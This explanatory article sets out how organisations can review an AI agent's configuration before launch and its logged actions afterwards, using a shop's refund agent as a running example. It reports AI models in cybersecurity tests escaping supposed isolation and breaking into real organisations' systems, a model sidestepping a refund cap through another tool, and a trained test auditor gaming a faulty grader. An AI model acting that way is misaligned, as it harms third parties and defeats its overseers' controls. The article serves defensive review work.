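# Readiness reviews for AI agents: checking the configuration before launch and the logged actions after it

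## What are the two readiness reviews of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps and acts on other systems, for example by looking up records, changing files or moving money. A readiness review is a formal decision on whether a system is fit for real use. An organisation that runs an agent can hold two, one before real use begins and one after. In the pre-launch review, reviewers inspect and test the agent's set-up. In the post-launch review, they compare the agent's logged actions with what the organisation had agreed to let it do.

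The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that deploy agents, lists features that most agents share. These agents typically plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Software agents are an old idea, and some run on fixed rules. Agents built on generative models are harder to review because nobody can tell from the code what they will do.

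### How a tool call becomes an action

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions that developers connect to it, such as searching a database or issuing a payment. Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle its customer service. The agent may read orders and refund up to 200 dollars per order. Larger refunds need a named person's approval, and the agent may not send email outside the company.

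A customer writes in the shop's chat window that a 120-dollar kettle arrived broken. The agent's software, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, sends the model this message with its instructions and a list of the tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. The software reads the call and, if it lets the call through, sends a request to the payment service with a credential, a digital key that identifies the sender and carries certain rights. The payment service checks the key and pays the refund. Its reply goes back to the model as text, and the model writes its next step, such as a message to the customer or another tool call.

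Several controls along this chain can stop an action, and the instructions are the weakest. They make an unwanted call less likely, but a model whose instructions forbid refunds over 200 dollars can still output a call for a 900-dollar refund. The agent's software can reject that call or hold it until a person approves. The payment service can refuse any request that the key doesn't cover, such as a transfer to a bank account unrelated to any order. For some actions, the network has no route to the target. IMDA similarly distinguishes structural or rule-based controls from "prompt-layer" controls, which are part of the written instructions.

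Records come from the same places. The agent's software can log each call and reply, while the payment service keeps its own log of what it paid and when. A log kept by the system the agent acts on, such as the payment service's, is a system-side record.

Not every agent has such clear checkpoints. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, so they can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. The software may then have no refund call to inspect, only a click on a button, so the receiving system has to do more of the checking.

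### Configuration, policy and trajectory

The control configuration is everything that sets what an agent can do. For the shop's agent it has eight parts.

| Item | Setting for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed release of an outside provider's language model; a switch to a newer release needs a new decision |
| Instructions | A written prompt, under version control, with the agent's role and the refund and email rules |
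| Tools | Four: read an order, issue a refund, request an approval, send an email |
| Credentials | A read-only key to the order database; a payment key that can refund existing orders and do nothing else; an internal mail account |
| Network access | The model provider, the chat window, the order database, the payment service, the approval system and the company mail server; no open internet |
| Limits | The refund tool adds up all refunds on an order and rejects a call that would take the total above 200 dollars without an approval; the mail server rejects outside addresses |
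| Approval rules | The head of customer service, whose name stands in the policy, approves larger refunds on a separate screen that the agent cannot operate |
| Logging | The agent's software logs every message, tool call and result; the database, payment service and mail server keep their own logs |

The approved policy is the written statement, signed by an accountable person, of what the agent may do and under which conditions. The enforced policy is what the running system actually permits or blocks. The two can differ without anyone noticing. The shop's approved policy, for example, allows 200 dollars in refunds per order. If the refund tool checked each refund separately instead of adding them up, it would permit two 150-dollar refunds on one order, 300 dollars in total, and neither would look wrong on its own.

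IMDA defines an agent's action-space as the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. It defines autonomy as the degree to which the agent decides its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The shop's configuration gives the agent a small action-space but a fair amount of autonomy, since the agent works alone until a refund exceeds the limit. This matches one of IMDA's four levels of human involvement, in which the agent operates and a human approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

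Once the accountable person signs, the exact versions and settings in the table become the baseline. The term comes from engineering, where NASA uses it for an agreed description of an item at a point in time, against which people can judge later changes.

Policy and configuration both exist before the agent does anything. When the agent runs, it leaves a trajectory, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) bases its whole approach on this record. In its version, each step holds the model's reasoning, the response or action the model proposed, the action the agent actually took, and what the environment returned. The paper argues that many failures show up only in the trajectory. For example, an agent can refund the wrong order and then send the customer a polite final message, and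 anyone who reads only that message will miss the mistaken refund.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

The pre-launch review checks whether the system, as configured, would keep to the approved policy, including in situations it has not yet faced. Reviewers judge this by inspecting the settings and running tests. The post-launch review uses the logs to check whether the agent's actions stayed within the approved policy over a stated period. Its findings do not cover anything after the last log entry.

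Clean logs don't prove that an agent's configuration is sound. An agent whose configuration lets it refund 900 dollars without approval may run for a year before any customer asks for that much. An agent that passed every check before launch may still break the policy in its first week, because somebody gave a credential more permissions after the review or because the model acted in a way it never did in the tests.

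Huo and colleagues point out that the same test, run twice on an unchanged agent, can produce different tool calls and different results. Most of the software covered by earlier readiness reviews did not vary in this way, so a single passed test is weaker evidence for an agent than for a conventional program.

The two claims are connected in one direction, since the logs can show that the pre-launch claim was false. They do so if they contain a real violation and the configuration still matches the baseline, however many tests the agent passed. If someone has changed the configuration since the original review, the violation may not be evidence against that review, but it may reveal a good deal about who was able to make the change.

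### Where the practice comes from

Software companies began doing readiness reviews to make services reliable rather than to grant permission. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the Production Readiness Review, which a service has to go through before Google's site reliability engineers (SREs, the staff who keep services running) take responsibility for it. Usually one to three engineers study the service, work through a checklist specific to it, agree on improvements with its developers and train the team that will take over. They check, for example, whether an update affects an unreasonably large share of the system at once, and whether the service reports its errors to central logging. They also read the service's recent incident reports.

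The simple form of this review usually checks whether a service that has already launched is ready for a handover. Google came to see this late start as the model's main limitation, since design changes are harder to make once a service runs at scale, and began to involve its engineers at the design stage.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, bases its readiness reviews on past failures. *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022) explains that AWS teams write an analysis after every significant incident, and the review programme turns the lessons into questions that all the other teams use to assess themselves. AWS's *Gaining adoption* adds that the process runs through the whole life of a service, though its name may suggest a pre-launch checklist. At least once a year, a team reviews its full service again, partly to verify that nothing has changed. For an agent, this yearly review would catch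 a credential whose access someone had widened since the last review, though possibly eleven months after the change.

The name "Operational Readiness Review" is older than cloud computing. DOE (1995), a US Department of Energy order, used it for certain restarts of nuclear facilities, including a restart after a shutdown caused by operations outside the facility's safety basis. Under the August 2026 version, DOE (2026), facilities in the two highest hazard categories may start or restart only after a readiness review and formal approval.

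NASA's *SWE-084*, a page of guidance on software audits, distinguishes two kinds of audit that apply to agents almost unchanged. In a functional configuration audit, auditors verify from test results that the product meets its requirements. In a physical configuration audit, they verify that the product matches its approved documentation, with the right parts in the right versions. For the shop, a physical audit would establish that the running refund tool is the version in the baseline, and a functional audit would establish that this version rejects a 201-dollar refund. A pre-launch review needs both because the version in the baseline could itself be faulty.

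NASA's guidance also says that auditors should have no direct responsibility for the product they audit, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's self-assessment. Self-assessment scales better, and AWS chose it to avoid slowing its developers down. For an agent that can move money, the NASA rule looks safer, because the people who wrote the agent's instructions will have trouble noticing what they forgot.

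Neither kind of audit involves reading logs of real use, so the post-launch review has less precedent. The nearest may be in spaceflight, where a standard from NASA's Goddard centre lists a separate post-launch assessment review directly after the operational readiness review.

### What exists for agents so far

No accepted standard combines the two reviews for AI agents. For the pre-launch review, Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough, and that practitioners rely on project-specific judgment. They also cite an empirical study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7 to 8 percent of tests addressed security, performance, privacy, policy compliance and similar requirements. Most published checklists seem to come from vendors with products to sell, though this is an impression rather than a count.

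Singapore's framework is the closest thing to official guidance on both reviews. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, dates the launch to 22 January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Before deployment, IMDA recommends testing overall execution accuracy, policy adherence and tool use. Afterwards, it recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring. It also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. IMDA accepts that people can't watch every agent workflow continuously at scale, which is a large part of the reason to review logs afterwards. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework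 For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Huo and colleagues offer a checklist that comes out of research on testing and debugging. It has ten questions in three phases.

Five of the questions come before deployment. Has the organisation set up a system that captures trajectories? Has it worked with experts in its own field to identify how agents tend to fail there? Has it defined acceptance criteria, preferably based on properties of trajectories or many runs rather than a single output? Has it run complete workflows in a staging environment (a close copy of the real one) and checked both the final answer and side effects, such as changed database records? Has it specified which decisions need human review and how to roll back?

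The next three recommendations apply to early deployment. The organisation should monitor trajectories with automatic alerts and regular manual sampling, and link users' complaints to the runs that caused them. It should also try to repair a failing run before rolling back or escalating, for instance by having the agent reflect and retry, or by re-running from the point of the fault. This last recommendation suits coding agents better than the shop's agent, because repeating a code edit is usually harmless, while repeating a refund call may pay the customer twice.

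The final two questions, which concern sustained use, are whether the organisation turns lessons from past trajectories into reusable knowledge and whether it measures and reports how thoroughly it has tested the agent.

The paper argues for its list without testing it, so it contains no evidence that organisations which follow the list have fewer failures. Its first phase corresponds well to a pre-launch review. The monitoring phase covers only part of a post-launch review, because the suggested alerts fire on unusual tool sequences, repeated failures and odd reasoning. An agent could break the policy in the same ordinary-looking way every day, as with the two 150-dollar refunds, without triggering any of them. To catch that, someone has to compare the agent's actions with the written policy.

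For the last phase, Huo and colleagues suggest that organisations update the agent's instructions, memory or tools with the lessons learned, then check that the agent does better on similar tasks. But each update changes the control configuration, so the updated agent is no longer the one that somebody approved. The paper lists who should audit the change when an agent alters its own behaviour as an open question.

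## What should a review check in the configuration before launch?

Reviewers can use four kinds of evidence about what an agent is able to do. The weakest is a statement that a control exists. Reading the configuration file is better. Working out the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything that its tools, credentials and roles together allow, is better still. The strongest evidence is a live probe, in which a reviewer attempts a forbidden action on the running system and sees it fail. Most reviews probably stop at the configuration file because the two stronger kinds of evidence take more work.

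### From a statement to a live probe

Suppose the online shop's reviewers ask about the rule that refunds above 200 dollars per order need approval. The developer honestly replies that the control is in place, thinking of a sentence in the agent's prompt. But a prompt can't block a refund call, so nothing enforces the rule.

*Run the Production Readiness Review*, a lesson from the web hosting company Vercel, sorts controls into useful categories. Teams may mark a control as "implemented" only if they have configured and verified it in their own deployment. If they have only seen it work elsewhere, it counts as "demonstrated". A "planned" control needs a named owner, and "not applicable" needs a written reason. A control that the team has only discussed, or that the product merely offers, gets no mark. The lesson is a vendor's teaching material and reports no results, but its categories are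 easy to adopt.

The reviewers open the refund tool's settings and find no limit. The developers add one that caps total refunds on each order at 200 dollars. The settings now match the approved policy, and reviewers who stopped here would pass the agent.

The configuration still has a fault, because the limit applies to the refund tool but not to the payment key. The payment service will refund any existing order in full for anyone who presents that key. The model can bypass the limit by sending a refund request through the order-reading tool. To save time, the developers built that tool as a general function that can send requests to any of the shop's internal services, and all four tools take their keys from one shared store. A reviewer could miss this fault because each settings file looks correct on its own.

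Reviewers find such faults by listing paths. A path consists of a tool that can send the request, a credential which that tool can use, and a network connection to the system that will carry the request out. An action belongs to the agent's effective permissions if at least one path leads to it. Amounts work in a similar way. Each path is as strict as its strictest control, but the agent as a whole is only as restricted as its loosest path:

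effective limit = the maximum, over all paths, of the lowest limit on each path

For a 900-dollar order, the payment service allows refunds of up to 900 dollars because it never refunds more than the customer paid. The refund tool has its own limit of 200 dollars, so the lowest limit on that path is 200. The order tool has no limit of its own, so the only limit on that path is the payment service's 900. The effective limit is the higher of the two paths' limits, 900 dollars. Removing the payment key from the order tool would lower it to 200. If the payment service supports limits on keys, a 200-dollar limit on the key itself would cap every path, including any the reviewers have overlooked.

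Roles make it harder to work out what an agent can do. A role is a set of rights that an administrator gives to a whole group of accounts. For example, the agent's mail account may belong to the shop's customer service group. An administrator may have let everyone in that group stand in for the head of customer service on the approval screen during last summer's holidays, and never taken the right back. The agent's account could then still approve refunds, including its own. This right wouldn't appear in the agent's settings, and nobody who works on the agent would have granted it. Reviewers will find such a right only if they list every right each account has, directly or through a group.

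Even a complete calculation is reliable only if the running system follows its files. For example, the agent's software might read its limits only when it starts. If the developers corrected the file on Tuesday but the program has been running since Monday, every file will contain the 200-dollar limit and the calculation will give 200, but the running tool will still pay any amount. A reviewer can detect this immediately by sending the tool a 201-dollar refund call.

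To test the refund limit, the reviewer should send a 201-dollar refund call straight to the tool under the agent's own identity. A request in the customer chat would not test the limit reliably, because the model may decline a refund that the tool would have paid. A 150-dollar refund sent directly to the tool should then succeed. If it also fails, an expired key or an outage may have caused the refusal at 201 dollars, and the test does not show whether the limit works. The reviewer should also check the payment service's own log, because money may have moved even if the tool returned an error. Using a test order that the shop has paid for with its own card keeps the damage small if the control is missing.

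The reviewer draws up the list of probes from both the approved policy and the paths. For the shop, the list would include two 150-dollar refunds on one order, a refund sent through the order tool, an approval from the agent's mail account, an email to an outside address and a request to a public website. In one of the five imagined failures that open Vercel's lesson, a user double-clicks a button and starts the same process twice. The shop's reviewer could also test for this by sending the same refund call twice and checking that the customer receives only one payment.

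Probes also have limits. Each refusal is evidence about only one action, on one path, at one moment. Reviewers should not test destructive actions, such as deleting the customer database, on the real system, so they have to probe a copy and then confirm that its settings match the real system's. Probes also miss any forbidden action that nobody thought to list.

### How to make a baseline

Once the probes have passed, the shop needs a precise record of what passed. Software companies already keep a related record, the software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program so that a company can check whether it uses one with a known flaw. The shop could learn from such a list that its agent contains a library for sending email, but not whether the agent may write to people outside the company.

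*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a bill of materials for authority, a structured file that records what a particular version of an agent may do. Its fields cover the agent's owner and purpose, its model and prompts, each tool with its permissions and side effects, credentials, approval steps, the emergency stop, network access and logging. It also has fields for two things that the shop's configuration doesn't cover, memory that an agent keeps between conversations and work that it delegates to other agents. The refund agent has neither, but it is still worth writing "none" in those fields, because a later version with a memory will then differ visibly from the approved one.

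Dutta and Moharir filled in the file for 13 open-source agents. They then made up to three random changes to each file, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and ran a program that compares the two versions. The program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each. This was almost guaranteed because they changed the same fields that the program compares, and they claim no more than this. Their auditability scores, which measure whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident, are more informative. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. Dutta and Moharir devised the scale themselves, so the exact scores matter less than the fact that they are low.

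The file also yields an overall risk score, but the shop should not use it to decide whether to launch an agent. Dutta and Moharir computed the score by a second method and found that the two methods ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave an agent the same risk label only 46 percent of the time. They recommend using the score to sort agents and notice changes.

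A bigger weakness, which Dutta and Moharir acknowledge, is that the inventory depends on accurate declarations. If the shop's developer types "refund limit: 200 dollars" from memory, the entry is no more reliable than if the developer had said it in a meeting. The shop could instead fill in the file from the effective permissions that its reviewers computed, and record for each entry whether somebody stated, read, computed or probed it.

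After the inventory, the shop should take a fingerprint of every field that affects what the agent can do under the policy. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single character, the program computes a different string, so two people can check that they hold identical files by comparing the strings. Tool descriptions are easy to forget. The model reads these short texts when it chooses a tool, so an edit to one can change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same. Dutta and Moharir's file has fingerprints for both prompts and tool descriptions.

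| Item | What the shop fingerprints | What can still change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name of the provider's release, with its settings | Anything the provider alters behind that name |
| Instructions | The full text of the prompt | Text that reaches the model during a run, such as customers' messages |
| Tools | The code and description of all four tools | The behaviour of the services that the tools call |
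| Credentials | A list of keys and accounts with their computed rights, never the secret keys themselves | Rights that an administrator adds to a group after the shop made the list |
| Network access | The rules on which connections the network allows | Connections that an outside company controls |
| Limits | The amounts and the rule for adding up refunds | Old values in a program that nobody restarted |
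| Approval rules | The threshold and the approver's account | Who knows the password to that account |
| Logging | Which events each system logs and how long it keeps them | A log store that is full and drops new entries |

The right-hand column shows why a matching fingerprint can't replace the probes. In most rows, the change happens outside the files the shop controls, or in a running program that no longer matches those files.

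The accountable person signs an approval that includes a single fingerprint computed from all eight. The shop then has to release exactly the version that it tested. If it builds the software again for release, the second build can pick up a newer library or a different settings file, so it is safer to build once, test that build and release the same package. The release program can compute the fingerprint again and block the agent from starting if it differs from the signed one. In effect, this carries out NASA's physical audit at every start. Some settings, such as the address of the payment service, have to differ between the test and the real system. The shop should list those separately and, after release, repeat the probes that depend on them.

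Later comparisons with the baseline can reveal configuration drift. They cannot reveal a fault that was in the baseline from the start.

### The case that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a case in which two organisations relied on a control that did not exist. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests that the company runs before it releases a model. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments involved.

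Anthropic's prompts for the exercises described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about this access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could search. In several runs, a model went onto the internet, found real companies' systems and gained unauthorised access to them.

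On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July for tests that had internet access when they shouldn't have. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents.

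The review covered 141,006 runs. Six of them led to unauthorised access at three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Four of the six hit the same organisation and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic informed Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

These counts were too low. On 9 September Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed until August and brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

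In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that they had acted recklessly in pursuit of their task. But the configuration was the same in both accounts, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

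Anthropic had only the weakest kind of evidence for isolation: an understanding with its partner and a sentence in a prompt, neither of which anyone had tested. A live probe would have taken seconds. Before the exercise starts, a program on the test machine requests a public web page, and the exercise goes ahead only if the request fails. Reading the configuration might also have been enough to find the problem. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, citing a Bloomberg interview, reports that Irregular's chief executive said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests.

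Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations began, and monitoring the logs in real time, would have surfaced the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Of these measures, only the validation could have found the fault before any model ran. Anthropic is judging in hindsight and has an interest in the cause being easy to fix, but the missing check was so simple that its claim is hard to doubt.

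A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The model under test first analyses the environment's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should do this without internet access, and ideally inside a second isolated environment, so that a model that escapes is still contained.

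Anthropic also recommends that partners confirm an exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it. This applies to agents in ordinary use too. The shop could check what its agent attempts when the order database is down and a customer is waiting for a refund.

Anthropic also recommends that prompts state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims like "You do not have internet access". If the isolation is missing, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The shop's prompt should therefore forbid refunds above 200 dollars without approval and leave out any assurance that the refund tool would block them.

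OpenAI, like Anthropic, accepted Irregular's isolation without testing it, or at least without a test that worked. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also given its models internet access in exercises meant to be isolated. Irregular has called the access unintentional. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company also maintains that a full test of a model's cybersecurity capabilities requires internet access, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for a discussion of standards for such access. If Irregular is right, some tests will need partial access, which takes more probing to check than no access. The reviewer has to show that the permitted addresses respond, then try a good selection of the others to check that they are blocked.

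The shop should therefore test the controls that other companies operate for it. It relies on the payment service to refuse refunds above the price of an order. The service's documentation may well describe that refusal correctly, but the shop should still test it, because Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed that the other had dealt with the matter.

### When a launch approval goes out of date

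Even a thorough review describes the system on one day, and somebody may change the configuration the next. An approval can also become outdated when the configuration hasn't changed. Suppose the head of customer service approves a $900 refund at 10:00, and at 10:05 a colleague agrees with the customer on a replacement instead. If the agent pays the refund at 10:10, the payment is wrong even though every control worked.

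*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues that an organisation should require fresh authorisation for consequential actions when the agent takes them. The paper borrows this idea from professions such as medicine. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug goes through only with a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration.

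In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent cannot carry out actions that the organisation has designated as high-risk. If the shop adopted this design, the refund agent would hold no key for large refunds. To refund 900 dollars, it would first declare that intention to a separate program, the hub. The hub would then issue a random identifier for the request and a list of facts that need to be confirmed. The order database might have to confirm the price, the payment service that nobody has refunded the order yet, and the approval system that the head of customer service agreed to the refund.

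Each source answers with a signed attestation, which contains a short statement of the fact, the request's identifier and an expiry time. The source signs it with a key that only it holds, and the hub can check the signature with the matching public key. The agent carries the attestations to the hub but can't forge or alter them, and it can't reuse an approval from another refund because the identifier would be wrong. The hub checks that every attestation is present, genuine, current and tied to this request, then applies a fixed rule. If the rule permits the refund, the hub either pays it or issues a permission for this action only, and it records the decision in a log where later tampering would show. Otherwise, it refuses the refund.

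Salfeld-Nebgen applies the design to an agent that wants to deploy new software. The hub requires attestations that the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, that two people approved the change, that no review comment is still open, and that a scan found no serious vulnerability. It would reject an attestation issued for a request made the day before.

The paper includes a proof of concept but no measurements, and it describes the design's limits. The hub governs only the actions the organisation has designated, so it does not cover an action left off the list by mistake. It can verify that the payment service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each have proper evidence. Collecting attestations takes time and engineering work, more than looking up an order would justify.

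The design still depends on a pre-launch review, even though it seems to replace it. If the agent still has a payment key, as it did through the order tool, it can pay without going through the hub. Reviewers would still have to compute the effective permissions, this time to show that every path to a large refund passes through the hub.

A gap also remains between the check and the action. An attestation valid for five minutes can become false after one minute, as the colleague's agreement with the customer did. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short expiry times or a second check immediately before the action. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) tries to close the gap for database changes by checking at the commit, when the database makes a change permanent.

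In their design, trusted software sits between the agent and its sources and records every value the agent sees. When the agent proposes a change, the database locks the affected records so nobody else can alter them, compares their current values with the recorded ones, and keeps the lock until the change is permanent. For facts stored elsewhere, such as a manager's approval, the system that issued the approval can reserve it for this one change until the commit ends.

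He and Yu offer two versions. The strict version rejects a proposal if anything the agent relied on has changed. The compatible version rechecks the proposed change against current data and policy, and accepts it if it is still allowed.

He and Yu tested both versions on a PostgreSQL database with simulated agents that placed supply orders after an average of 1.4 seconds of "reasoning". They report that both versions accepted and rejected proposals as specified in 28 staged situations, each repeated 100 times. A database with only its ordinary protections accepted the order in every run where someone had already revoked the authority for it. The extra checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to a commit.

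In a further experiment, evidence or policy rules changed while the agents were working. When this drift affected 20 percent of transactions, the strict version committed 80.1 percent of all transactions and the compatible version 92.8 percent. The compatible version therefore committed roughly 13 of every 20 proposals that had gone stale.

The 80.1 percent follows almost by definition, because a system that rejects every stale proposal will commit about 80 percent when 20 percent are stale. The share that the compatible version rescued, 63.8 percent, depends on how often the artificial changes left an order within the limits, so it can't be transferred to the shop or any other real workload. He and Yu describe the measurements as specific to their prototype, workload and hardware, and leave production use to future work.

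One of the 28 situations also contains an arithmetic error. An agent proposes an order of 60 while the existing exposure rises from 20 to 45 and the cap falls from 100 to 80. He and Yu report that the compatible version correctly accepts the order because 60 plus 45 is at most 80, but the sum is 105. This may be a misprint, but as printed, the prototype accepted an order that exceeds the cap. This is also the only situation designed to show the compatible version accepting a change that strict checking would reject.

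For refunds, the strict version seems the better starting point. A rejected refund takes a few seconds and a second attempt, while the compatible version needs an extra rule for deciding what is still allowed, which somebody could get wrong. Neither version fully covers the shop's case, because the money moves at an outside payment service whose records the shop's database cannot lock. For outside actions, He and Yu rely on repeated delivery to a receiving system that carries out each numbered request only once. Their guarantees also cover only inputs that the developers registered. If nobody registered the colleague's note about the replacement, the refund may go through.

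If the shop adopted checks at the moment of action, it would use them only for refunds above 200 dollars, not for order lookups. The hub's rules, its list of trusted public keys and the expiry times would then be part of the control configuration, with their own fingerprints and probes. A reviewer could send the hub an expired approval, then a valid approval for a different order, and check the payment service's log to confirm that no money moved.

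## How much can test runs before launch show?

Probes can confirm that the refund tool rejects a 201-dollar call. To learn before launch how often the agent makes mistakes that the configuration permits, such as refunding the wrong order, the shop has to run the whole agent on realistic requests and look at what it does.

Testers run an agent before launch either to find failures or to estimate how often it will fail in use, and the two kinds of results are easy to confuse. To find failures, testers pick the requests that seem most likely to cause them. The resulting failure rate depends on how hard and how cleverly they looked, so it can't be used as a forecast. A forecast requires test requests that resemble real ones, but testing with those is a poor way to find rare faults.

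### Searching for failures

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do the searching. Their auditor plays a customer chatting with a flight-booking agent and sees only the agent's replies. Separate checkers read the full trajectory, including the tool calls, and compare it with 20 written policies, such as a passenger limit and a ban on revealing internal fare codes.

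At each training step, the auditor drafts four customer messages for the same point in a conversation. The software plays each one forward for three turns against the booking agent, which never changes, and the checkers score the results. Training then makes the better-scoring messages more likely. The auditor earns the most for severe violations. It gets full credit the first time it triggers a policy in a conversation, half credit the second time and nothing after that, so it can't keep collecting points by repeating one easy violation. It also earns a little for getting the agent to use new tools, and loses credit for messages that no real customer would write.

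Mishra and colleagues then compared several ways of testing the same booking agent on 50 new travel scenarios. Conversations without probing exposed violations of 1 policy out of 20. A larger model that played the customer without training exposed violations of 7, and the best trained auditors exposed violations of 12. The checkers recorded 28 violations per 100 conversations without probing, 620 with the untrained model and 1,176 with one of the best trained auditors. The agent was the same in all three cases, so the 42-fold difference between the lowest and highest counts comes entirely from the testing.

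Those counts are shaky because a language model judged compliance with four of the policies. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of its verdicts by hand, and it matched their consensus on only 39.6 percent. Its verdicts that the agent had acted without the customer's confirmation were all wrong, and one auditor had learned to get credit for these false alarms. Mishra and colleagues rescored everything with fixed rules, which lowered the best result from 12 policies to 11 and left the ranking unchanged. Under the corrected scoring, a fixed script of test conversations found 8 violations per 100 conversations, roughly a tenth as many as the trained auditors found. The conclusion still holds, but anyone who uses a model to grade test runs should first check a sample of its verdicts.

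A search for violations can also find none because the agent rarely or never took the relevant action. With one of the auditors, the booking agent ran 461 flight searches but made only three bookings and no cancellations. In one conversation, the auditor repeatedly asked for eight seats, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the conversation didn't test the passenger limit. If a search of the shop's agent finds no refund violations, the shop should check how many refunds the agent issued.

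The shop can keep each conversation that exposed a fault and rerun it after every change. But passing these reruns is weak evidence about other faults, because the developers had those same conversations in front of them when they made the repair.

### What 300 clean runs allow

Suppose the shop has fixed the faults it found. It then draws 300 requests at random from last year's customer messages, runs the agent once on each in a copy of its systems, and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that fits the result.

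If the agent fails on a share *p* of such requests, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below 0.99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An agent with a failure rate at or above that level would produce 300 clean runs at most one time in 20. The result is still compatible with an average of about 99 failures over 10,000 real tasks.

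| Clean independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate (95 percent confidence) | Failures this allows in 10,000 tasks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99 percent | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 percent | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 1 |

Whether 99 failures are acceptable depends on what goes wrong. The shop loses at most 19,800 dollars if each failure is a mistaken refund within the 200-dollar limit, but it probably shouldn't launch if each one sends a customer's address to another customer. Ruling out rare and serious failures by testing takes many clean runs, 30,000 in the last row of the table, and adding a control that blocks the action is usually less work.

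A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a well-known public collection, 59.4 percent of the time. At the same failure rate, the shop's agent would have a 74 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

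A failure rate estimated from test runs should be reported with its confidence level, because higher confidence requires more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that learns by trial and error, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence, and 59 to show it at 95 percent confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every failure and that all the runs use the same configuration. If the checker catches only half of the failures, the true failure rate could still be about 2 percent after 300 apparently clean runs. If the agent fails on run 180 and the developers correct its instructions, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested a version the shop no longer plans to launch.

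### Choosing an oversight rule and testing it on fresh cases

Most agents will sometimes fail, and an organisation can have people check some of their work. It then needs to know how reliable the agent and its reviewers are together. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a method for determining this combined reliability.

The organisation first writes down what counts as success, which can include following policy as well as reaching the right result. It sets a target, such as success in 95 percent of cases, and collects representative cases with known answers. It divides these into development cases, which are used to tune the system, and held-out cases, which nobody may use until tuning is finished. The agent works through the cases, and the software records each outcome along with a signal that will also be available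 in real use, such as the agent's stated confidence.

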